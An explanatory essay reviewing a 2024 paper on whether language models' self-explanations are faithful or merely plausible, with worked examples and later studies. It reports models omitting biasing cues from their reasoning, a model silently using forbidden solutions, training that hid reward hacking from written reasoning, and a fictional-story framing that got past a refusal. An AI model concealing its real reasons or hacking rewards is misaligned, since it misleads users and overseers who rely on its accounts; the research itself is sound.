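# "Faithfulness vs. Plausibility": Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju on How Language Models Explain Themselves

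## The paper and its two definitions

A self-explanation is a language model's account, in words, of why it produced an answer. For example, a chatbot may give reasons along with its answer to a user's question. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) asked how far people should trust such reasons. The three, who worked at Harvard University, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 7 February 2024 and the third version on 14 March.

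Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argue that language models are good at giving explanations that sound logical to people, but that nothing guarantees these explanations match the process that produced the answer. They suspect that current training widens this gap. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the process can do harm if a doctor or lawyer acts on it. They therefore argue that researchers should learn to measure and improve the accuracy of self-explanations.

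Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju call their paper a review. For evidence that self-explanations go wrong, its argument relies mostly on two sets of experiments that other groups published in 2023. They illustrate their terms with a handful of outputs from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, such as a step-by-step solution of 2x + 5 = 15, but they ran no systematic experiment. They drew no sample of questions, reported no rates and compared no models.

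### Three forms of self-explanation

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate two forms of self-explanation with a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Given the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok", the program answers "negative". A token-importance explanation lists the input words that mattered most to the answer, here "boring". A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Here, replacing "boring" with "great" would have made the label positive.

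The remaining form is the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. The paper's example is a sum about apples. For the film review, the model might write that "boring" is a complaint about the whole film and "visually ok" is faint praise for one part of it, so the review is negative overall.

The three forms differ in how easy they are to check. We can check the counterfactual by putting "great" into the sentence and running the program again, and the token-importance claim by deleting "boring" and seeing whether the label changes. A chain of thought yields no single prediction to test. It also comes before the answer, and every later word depends on the text already written, so the chain may be part of the process as well as a description of it. The paper's definitions cover all three forms, but the two sets of experiments behind its case on faithfulness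 both concern chains of thought, so they are little help in judging whether "boring" was the word that mattered.

### Plausible, faithful, correct

Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". Plausibility depends on the explanation and its reader, not on how the model works, so the same text may convince one reader and not another. They call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". This depends only on whether the explanation matches what happened inside the model, regardless of who reads it.

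"Faithfulness vs. Plausibility" takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg about how researchers evaluate explanations of language software. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many researchers failed to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. People who rate explanations are therefore rating plausibility.

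The 2024 definition of faithfulness has an all-or-nothing form, although the paper later mentions applications that need different levels of it. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness to come in degrees. They argued that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails, and they called strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. This graded version seems better for reading the evidence, because a few unfaithful explanations refute the claim that a model always explains itself accurately but do not show how often it fails on the task at hand.

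An explanation can be faithful or plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct. Suppose the film program labels the review positive because of the word "ok", and gives "ok" as its reason. The explanation is faithful even though the answer is wrong. If the program instead labels the review negative because it is short, but gives "boring" as its reason, the answer is right and the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on separating faithfulness from correctness, since people need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, likewise allow that an explanation can be faithful to a model that reasons badly.

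Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing faithfulness from correctness. *RFEval* (2026) planted reasoning for a wrong answer and found that models that stuck to it were "faithfully wrong". After accounting for differences between models and tasks, it found no detectable relation between accuracy and faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues do not always keep the two separate. For instance, they warn about plausible reasoning that rests on false facts. This is a real danger, but it is a failure of correctness, since a model can faithfully report that it relied on a false fact.

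### Testing without the true explanation

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. The makers of many language models keep the internals private, and even a researcher with full access would find billions of numbers and the arithmetic that combines them, rather than reasons. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes the same obstacle and instead uses self-consistency checks, which compare what a model writes about itself with how it behaves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) takes the more drastic approach of editing a model's stored knowledge, so that the experimenter knows in advance which of two explanations matches that knowledge.

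Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), used a simpler method to know part of what influenced a model's answer. They introduced the influence themselves. They showed the model several worked multiple-choice examples before the test question, and in the biased version they reordered the options in those examples so that the right answer was always (A). If the model chose (A) on the test question more often after the biased examples than after ordinary ones, the pattern must have influenced it, and a complete explanation would mention the pattern.

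The explanations did not. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models wrote reasoning that justified (A) on the new question. All four researchers behind the 2023 experiment also worked on this later paper, so its description is close to first-hand. Turpin's group also tested other biases, such as having the user suggest an answer. According to Barez and colleagues, biases towards wrong answers cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Chua and colleagues tested a wider range of biases and read 1,040 biased answers by hand. GPT-3.5 mentioned the influence in 4% of cases for two kinds of bias and never for the rest.

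Agarwal and colleagues describe this experiment less precisely. They write that Turpin's group reordered the options so that the answer always came first, but they do not say that the reordering took place in the examples. Their own illustration swaps the two options of a single question, whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence about football. GPT-3.5 picked option B both times. Its first explanation was that throw-ins are common in football, and its second was that midfielders do not usually take them. This suggests a bias towards the letter B, but it is only one pair of outputs, and a model that samples its words at random may contradict itself even without a swap. Turpin's experiment compares many answers with and without a known bias, so it can show that the bias changed the answers.

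The original design detects omissions, but a short account of a complicated process will always omit something. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. This is a reasonable objection to calling the explanation unfaithful, but perhaps a weaker defense of relying on it. A reader who wants to know why the model chose (A) still isn't told the fact that would have changed their mind about the answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) repeated the answer-always-first test on newer models trained specifically to reason, and these still rarely mentioned the pattern.

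The other experiments that the 2024 paper relied on change the explanation but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues looked for post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the answer is in effect already fixed and so does not determine it. They worked mainly with a model of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It had been tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly.

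One of their tests adds a mistake to the model's chain of thought. In a sample problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the chain and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Since the mistake changed the answer, the model was evidently using the chain. If it had ignored the mistake and answered 7.2%, it would have been right, but its answer would not have followed from the written reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) counts as unfaithful. Agarwal and colleagues also make a small error here: they describe a score based on the fraction of mistakes in the chain, but Lanham's group put one mistake in each chain and varied its position.

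### Early answering, worked through

Their other test for post-hoc reasoning is early answering, which cuts a chain of thought short and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by the Harvard group, explain it with the question "What is 5!?". The exclamation mark stands for a factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. (The 2024 paper uses the same sum for a classroom example.) The chain has three steps:

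1. 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5.
2. 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120.
3. So the final answer is 120.

The experimenter shows the model the question with none of the steps, then with the first step, the first two, and all three, each time recording the probability that the model answers 120. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Steps shown | Probability of 120, if the steps matter | Probability of 120, if the answer is fixed from the start |
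|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area over the curve | 0.37 | 0 |

On a graph of the probability against the fraction of the chain shown, the score is the area between the curve and the top. In the first case, the average heights over the three stretches are 0.3, 0.65 and 0.95. Each stretch is a third of the width, so the area under the curve is 1.9 ÷ 3, or about 0.63, and the score is about 0.37. In the second case, the curve runs along the top, so the score is 0.

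Ley and colleagues score each chain separately in this way. Lanham and colleagues scored whole sets of questions, using the share of answers that already matched the final one, and found large differences between them. Algebra word problems scored 0.44, and the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. An easy set of school science questions scored 0.02, and the model got 96% of them right with or without a chain of thought.

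As the easy science questions show, a score of 0 means that the model did not need the written steps to reach its answer, not that the steps are false. For example, the model that answers 120 at once scores 0 on early answering whether it stored "5! = 120" from its training text or multiplied the numbers internally before writing a word. The written multiplication misdescribes what the model did in the first case but describes it rather well in the second.

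Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though they see no strong reason to expect it. Their results suggest that the score depends heavily on how easy the question is for the model. On addition problems, the chain of thought made less difference to larger models than to smaller ones, and less difference on easier sums. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that when a model already strongly favoured an answer, it mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model had no strong leaning.

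A high score needs the same caution. In the invented example, much of the rise comes at step 2, where the number 120 first appears and the model could copy it. A chain that argues for (A) after a series of examples all answered (A) might also score very well on early answering, because the argument does lead the model to its answer, without showing why the model argued for (A).

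## Does training make explanations plausible at the cost of faithfulness?

Agarwal and colleagues blame training for the gap between how convincing and how accurate self-explanations are. They also suggest that demand for user-friendly products pushes developers towards more plausible explanations, which "may come at the cost of diminishing their faithfulness". There is now considerable evidence for the gap, but the evidence that making explanations more plausible makes them less faithful comes mainly from experiments in which a model scored better by leaving something out.

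### The argument, step by step

A language model first learns to continue human writing by training on trillions of words and word fragments. People give reasons in much of that writing, so a model that imitates it well will give reasons that sound human. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are "plausible by default", which seems right. But these explanations could still be unfaithful, because nothing at this stage compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that if a model imitates human explanations but solves the task differently from people, its explanations may reveal little about how it works.

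Agarwal and colleagues say that RLHF rewards responses that are "simply coherent to a human evaluator", which they treat as equivalent to rewarding plausibility. Their account is too simple, since raters also mark down answers they know to be wrong. But it is mostly right for explanations, because people who rate an explanation by reading it are rating its plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

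The third premise is that most evaluations of self-explanations also measure plausibility, which would let a loss of faithfulness go unnoticed. Agarwal and colleagues support this premise weakly. They cite four works to show that research overemphasizes plausibility, but earlier in the paper they cite the same four to show that plausible reasoning can be factually wrong, which is a different point. They make a stronger point when they note that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness, because without one developers can't easily reward it.

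In 2023, Lyu and colleagues proposed getting around this problem by having a model translate its reasoning into symbolic steps and an ordinary program compute the answer from those steps. Agarwal and colleagues object that the program merely reflects what people find plausible. This objection seems misplaced. If the program computes the answer from the written steps, those steps did produce the answer, whoever designed the program. But the method doesn't show why the model wrote those steps and not others.

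Even if all three premises hold, they do not show that training makes explanations less faithful, because rewarding one property does not by itself lower another. Suppose a rater compares pairs of explanations and always prefers the more convincing one. If the more convincing explanation is also the more faithful one in half of the pairs, training should not push faithfulness in either direction. Faithfulness falls only if the more convincing explanation is usually the less faithful one.

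If the film program answers "negative" because of the word "boring", the faithful explanation is also the convincing one, and RLHF would reinforce it. If it answers "negative" because the review is short, the faithful explanation sounds silly, and RLHF would reinforce the unfaithful one that cites "boring". A low rating might also teach the program to stop relying on length, which would make "boring" the true reason in future. So the effect of RLHF depends on how often a model decides for reasons that raters dislike, and on whether the training changes those reasons or only the explanations. Agarwal and colleagues do not estimate either.

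### Predicting the model from its explanation

The main study that Agarwal and colleagues discuss under the third premise, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), measured something much closer to faithfulness than to plausibility. It tested simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this a special case of faithfulness in which people do the predicting. This study alone cannot refute the premise, which is about most evaluations, but it is an odd choice to support it.

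In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. Chen and colleagues generated up to ten such related questions for each explanation and calculated precision, meaning how often the reader's prediction was right. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision averaged about 80% on yes-or-no questions, compared with about 50% for guessing. To check the method, they also made models defend answers that the models had not chosen. Precision then fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that do not fit the model.

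When a reader uses a model's explanation to predict its other answers, a wrong prediction does not always mean the explanation was unfaithful. Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation includes the claim that omnivores can use chopsticks, but which then answers that pigs cannot. If the model does not class pigs as omnivores, its answer is consistent with its explanation, and the reader's mistake was to assume that the model shared this knowledge.

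People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Across the four explanations the researchers collected for each question, plausibility and precision had a correlation of +0.012, practically zero. Raters agreed with one another far better, at +0.388, so noise in their ratings can't account for the result. Chen and colleagues concluded that training for human approval may not make explanations more informative about the model, and Agarwal and colleagues accurately repeat this. However, the finding supports only a gap between plausibility and faithfulness. If greater plausibility reduced faithfulness, we would expect a negative correlation. The study also didn't compare a model before and after RLHF, which would be necessary to test whether training makes explanations less faithful.

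Later work confirms the gap on other tasks. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to explain their answers on three classification tasks by picking out parts of the input or giving a counterfactual. The explanations largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully follow the models' decisions, and some of the counterfactuals did not change the model's answer. Randl and colleagues suggest that when a model picks out important words, it is guessing at an explanation from its training data. This fits the premise about pretraining well, but it doesn't show whether RLHF widens the gap.

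### A reward model that receives only text

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) ran the most direct test of the premise about RLHF in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They studied reward models, networks that score responses in place of a human rater. In their "Math Book" experiment, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, an algebra problem and a "book" of three problems that included the test problem and its solution. They told the model in the prompt not to use the solutions.

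To test whether the model used the forbidden solutions anyway, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the solution in the prompt with one from an unrelated problem. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the real solution, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book was only 1.6 points higher. The model was therefore already relying on the forbidden solution before any reward model was used, and its responses rarely acknowledged this.

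The reward model sees only the prompt and the response, not the computation that produced the response. A response that copies the answer and adds a tidy derivation may therefore look exactly like one that solves the problem honestly. The reward model can penalize the admitted use of a cue, but not a use that the response doesn't mention. In line with this, Ferreira and colleagues found that right answers scored higher than wrong ones, and that among right answers, those that admitted using the book scored lower than those that didn't.

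They then had the model write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgement of the forbidden solutions fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.7%, or by about two or three responses in a test set of 254 problems. The forbidden solutions don't explain all of the extra accuracy. The advantage over prompts without the real solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so accuracy must have risen even more without the solution than with it. It is safer to conclude that the answers the reward model selected still benefited from the forbidden solutions and were no more likely to acknowledge them.

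A companion experiment on gender stereotypes shows more clearly that selection can increase reliance on a cue. The model was told to fill in "his" or "her" in sentences that mentioned a profession, such as toolmaker, and to avoid stereotypes. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the profession's effect grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgement rose less, from 23.3% to 30.3%.

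Selecting among responses leaves the model unchanged, so Ferreira and colleagues also trained models on the reward model's preferences. For each prompt, they trained the model to favour the highest-scoring of ten responses over the lowest-scoring. They made eight comparisons, covering both tasks, two reward models and two ways of choosing the final answer. In seven, the trained model relied on the cue more than the original had, without acknowledging it correspondingly more often.

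They reduced the problem by telling the reward model whether the answer had changed when they removed the cue. The improvement is good evidence that the reward model's lack of this information was part of the cause. But the experiment also put a forbidden solution in the prompt, so a model that used it had to admit breaking a rule to explain its answer honestly. Ordinary requests to a chatbot rarely put a model in this position.

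Google reported a related effect in October 2026, after a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google analysed a small training run, separate from its released models. It published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

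The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, so the penalty changed what the model wrote without stopping the hacking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training in general is unlikely to explain the change. Because faithfulness fell during training, this is more direct evidence that training can reduce it than anything Agarwal and colleagues could cite in 2024. But the penalty targeted mentions of hacking directly, whereas human raters who prefer coherent explanations apply much less specific pressure.

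### Larger models and phi-CCT

Siegel and colleagues found that more fluent and capable models tended to explain themselves more faithfully, whereas we might expect the reverse if plausibility generally came at the cost of faithfulness. They tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. In one case, changing "building" to "greyish building" in a description of a street scene led a model to conclude that a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping and left out "greyish".

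Their measure, phi-CCT, is the correlation across many inputs between whether an inserted phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions that phrase. The following counts are invented to show the calculation.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 60 | 40 |
| Word did not change the answer | 90 | 810 |

The model mentions 60% of the words that mattered and 10% of those that didn't. To get phi-CCT, we multiply the two counts that a faithful model would make large (60 × 810), subtract the product of the other two (40 × 90), and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals (100 × 900 × 150 × 850). The result is about 0.42, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score of a model that mentions words regardless of their influence. An earlier test counted only how often explanations included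 influential words, so a model could get a perfect score by copying out the whole question, which scores 0 on phi-CCT.

The measure is biased against long explanations, because they mention many words that don't change the answer. Random words rarely change an answer, and for one large model on one dataset only 1.4% did. Siegel and colleagues therefore designed another score that accounts for differences in length, and larger models did better on that too. The trend may still depend on the kind of test, since GPT-4 scored as less faithful than weaker models in the Harvard group's own later experiments.

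Model size is also a poor measure of how much RLHF a model received, so the gains with size do not show that tuning for users helps faithfulness. The same study makes a more relevant comparison between 34 basic models and versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions. The tuned versions could adjust the length of their explanations on request, but they were not clearly better at separating influential words from the rest.

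Siegel and colleagues did not measure plausibility, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues measured both faithfulness and plausibility in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, published in September 2026. They had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. An edit counted as faithful if the answer did change. They measured plausibility by how much the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence. Both scores rose with model size, with correlations of 0.87 for faithfulness and 0.78 for plausibility. Faithfulness rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

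This is the best evidence here against a general trade-off, although the test favours competent models. A model that judges film reviews well can write a review that anyone would call positive, and then call it positive itself, without any special knowledge of how it works. The experiment also found a small trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits agreed more with people but changed the models' answers less often.

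### When an honest explanation scores lower

These results seem to differ according to whether the model can earn more reward by hiding something. In the Math Book experiment and Google's training run, a model could score better by using a shortcut and not mentioning it. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, which offered no such advantage. They argue that on tasks like these an accurate model's explanations can probably be both plausible and faithful, because its actual reasons are ones that people would accept. A reward can also encourage disclosure. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, 2026) showed this by rewarding models for phi-CCT itself.

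This explains how training reduces faithfulness better than it explains the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. The model that failed to mention "greyish" probably had no usable record of the word's influence and gave the reason a person would give. It seems unlikely that it was protecting a reward. Failures caused by a missing record may become rarer as models improve, even while a badly designed reward produces more concealment. Kalyvas and colleagues reduced faithfulness with a prompt, without any reward.

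It is much less clear how often ordinary RLHF gives a model a reason to hide something. Ethical questions are a plausible place to look, since a model may have learned that raters dislike some of its actual reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations were least useful for predicting models' choices in moral dilemmas about road accidents, and most useful for predicting their answers on diabetes data. That is consistent with models hiding their reasons on ethical questions, but moral dilemmas differ from medical records in many other ways. The same study found highly misleading explanations in about 7% of cases for frontier models, compared with about 15% for two very small ones. Siegel and colleagues warn that such averages could be too reassuring. A model might learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its reasons, and it would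 still do well on a test of ordinary questions.

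## The medical, safety and classroom examples

Agarwal and colleagues use three examples to argue about the harm an explanation can do to the person who relies on it: a doctor misled about a patient's risk of epilepsy, a chatbot that seems to misdescribe why it refused a dangerous request, and a student who would learn less from a faithful explanation than from a textbook one. Average rates of misleading explanations do not measure this harm. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether an explanation needs to be faithful or plausible should depend on how it will be used.

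### The epilepsy prediction

Agarwal and colleagues imagine a language model trained further on old medical records to predict a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's output lists the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level as the reasons for its prediction, but the prediction was actually based on something like the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. Because the stated reasons sound medically sensible, the physician accepts the prediction without further checks and may misdiagnose the patient. The case is hypothetical, so it shows how an unfaithful explanation could do harm but not how often this happens.

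A specialist might not find this explanation convincing. According to *Structural brain imaging biomarkers for predicting seizure recurrence*, doctors diagnose epilepsy after a second seizure, or after a first one if an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) or an MRI scan shows a relevant abnormality. In *Presence of interictal epileptiform EEG discharges implies increased risk of recurrence*, a taskforce of two international medical bodies found that seizures recurred in 60% of patients with a certain EEG abnormality and 40% of those without it. The taskforce also lists earlier brain injury, abnormal brain imaging and a first seizure at night as risk factors. Researchers are still studying markers in blood and other fluids, according to *Biofluid Biomarkers of Neuronal and Glial Injury in Epilepsy and Seizures*. A neurologist would probably ask why the explanation left out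 the EEG and the scan. The example would work better if the model had falsely cited an abnormal EEG.

Agarwal and colleagues also assume that the timing of visits is useless information. They call it a non-medical factor that does not influence epilepsy, but a factor can predict an illness without influencing it. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthetic care and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest ones. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day a doctor orders a test can predict death better than the result does, partly because doctors order tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them. A recent visit might likewise mean that somebody was already worried, so the epilepsy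 prediction could be fairly accurate.

The false explanation would still do harm. A doctor who thinks the prediction comes from blood tests will treat it as new evidence, when it may only reflect another doctor's suspicion. The prediction could also fail as soon as the clinic changed how it schedules appointments, and nobody would know to watch for that. A faithful explanation would reveal both problems, so the example supports the demand for faithfulness even if the prediction is usually right.

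### What models cite on medical exam questions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured whether real models misreport which facts about a patient mattered. They took 30 medical licensing exam questions about imaginary patients. A helper model listed the facts in each question and rewrote the question with one fact removed at a time. The model under test then answered every version 50 times. A fact had a large effect if removing it shifted the model's answers a lot. Like phi-CCT, the faithfulness score is a correlation, here between the size of each fact's effect and how often the model's explanations implied that the fact had influenced the answer.

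GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). With intervals this wide, 30 questions are too few to show that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful. All three intervals lie above zero, so the explanations contained at least some information about what influenced the models' answers.

One question concerns a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice. She is alert when she reaches the hospital, but refuses more fluids and then her meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the facts:

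| Fact about the patient | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Anyone reading these explanations would have got the order of importance backwards. Claude scored -0.27 on this question and GPT-4o scored 0.13. Both scores are very uncertain, and neither is comparable with GPT-3.5's 0.50, which covers all 30 questions. As in the epilepsy example, the explanations cite respectable medical facts and leave out a more influential one. But a patient's mental state, unlike the weekday of an appointment, is a sensible thing to consider when choosing a treatment.

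These three models are now old. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have also since replaced, on 100 questions from the same collection. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the part of the question it relied on, and the researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. Many of the quoted passages were evidently not necessary, but this is weak evidence that the models ignored them, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same answer, and a model that uses all of them can still reach that answer when one is missing.

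Their other main test comes closer to the epilepsy example. They added a line to the question that named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor could at least see such a hint in the question. A subtler influence had almost no effect. After three worked examples whose answer was always B, the models wrongly chose B in at most 2% of cases.

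### The refused request

The safety example uses real outputs from GPT-3.5. The model refuses a request for dangerous information and names two words in the request as the important ones. When the user sets the same request inside a fictional story, the model complies. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the refusal was not based on the named words, and suggest that it came from hand-designed filters. They worry that a user who reads the first explanation will trust the model's safety training too much.

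The outputs show that the safety training failed, but not that the explanation was unfaithful. A word can decide the answer in one context and be outweighed in another. The film program, for example, might label the earlier review negative because of "boring" but label "I expected it to be boring, but I loved it" positive. The second label would not prove that "boring" had been irrelevant to the first. Similarly, the dangerous words may have caused the refusal, and the story may have outweighed them. When GPT-3.5 explained why it had complied, it listed the dangerous request among the important words, along with details of the story.

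A better test would change the named words and leave the rest of the request alone. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* describes such a test for ordinary classification tasks. The model lists the words it needs to classify a text, the researchers replace them with a marker for missing text, and the model classifies the text again, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The second attempt must take place in a new session so that the earlier conversation can't influence the result. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did well on two of four tasks. A failure is less informative than a pass, since a differently worded prompt might have produced a better explanation.

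Deleting the dangerous words from a refused request would be too easy a test, because the request would then be harmless and any model should answer it. A more useful test would put the same words into an innocent question, perhaps about history. If the model refused that too, it would probably be reacting to the words themselves. The researchers could also replace the dangerous item with an equally dangerous one. If the model still refused, the particular word would matter less than the danger. Agarwal and colleagues report no such comparison.

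Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that word-removal tests work on language models. A model may answer from background knowledge once the words are gone, or change its answer because a comma is missing. Damaged text can also cause a refusal, which would be a problem in a test of refusals. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that such tests measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. That may be enough for a user who wants to know which requests the model will refuse, but not for a developer who needs to know whether the model will still refuse those requests when they are disguised in a new way.

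Even so, the suspicion behind the example was reasonable. In a separate experiment on social bias, Matton and colleagues did remove a detail and ask again. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a library bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the models' refusal to choose, but their explanations left it out. Matton and colleagues found the same pattern in many other questions and suggest that safety training causes it.

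### Explaining 5! to a student

In the classroom example, a student asks a model what 5! equals. A faithful explanation would describe how the model arrived at 120, perhaps by recalling it from training. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this would not help the student learn, but that the textbook steps, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, would.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju are right about what the student needs, but the textbook steps explain why 5! equals 120, not why the model answered 120. The steps would explain this equally well in a printed book. Faithfulness is a standard for explanations of why the model gave its answer, and the student did not ask about that. So the example doesn't show that an unfaithful account of a model is sometimes better than a faithful one.

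The student also needs the steps to be correct, so plausibility isn't quite the right standard here either. A faithful account may also help the student. If the model only recalled that 5! is 120, its success there is little evidence that it can work out 23!, and the student would have good reason to check its answer for 23!.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, takes this distinction further and denies that self-explanations explain the model at all. Sarkar calls them "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts new text, just as it did for the answer. It cannot report on the earlier computation because it has no access to a record of it. Sarkar argues that such text can still be useful. If a program writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, the user mostly needs to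 know what the formula does, not how the model produced it.

Sarkar's argument shows that a model cannot look up its reasons, but the reasons it gives could still be correct. The film program might name "boring" only because a person would, yet that word could still have decided the label. The positive scores on medical questions suggest that explanations have some connection to what influenced the answer. The argument is weaker still for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can change it.

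### Does the use decide?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that faithfulness "cannot be compromised" in healthcare, finance and law, but that plausibility comes first in teaching and storytelling. In medicine they want faithful explanations, even implausible ones, because a clinician could then see that the model had considered the wrong things.

The need for faithfulness does depend on how an explanation is used, but uses differ within a field. A doctor who asks a chatbot how two drugs interact is in the same position as the student and needs correct pharmacology. Even in education, a pupil whose essay a model has graded needs the real reason for the grade. Faithfulness seems to matter most when people use an explanation to judge the model or contest its decision.

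A real legal case shows that faithfulness is not always the most useful safeguard. Sarkar describes how New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. A faithful account of how the model produced the citation might have warned the lawyers, but a search of those databases would have shown that the case did not exist.

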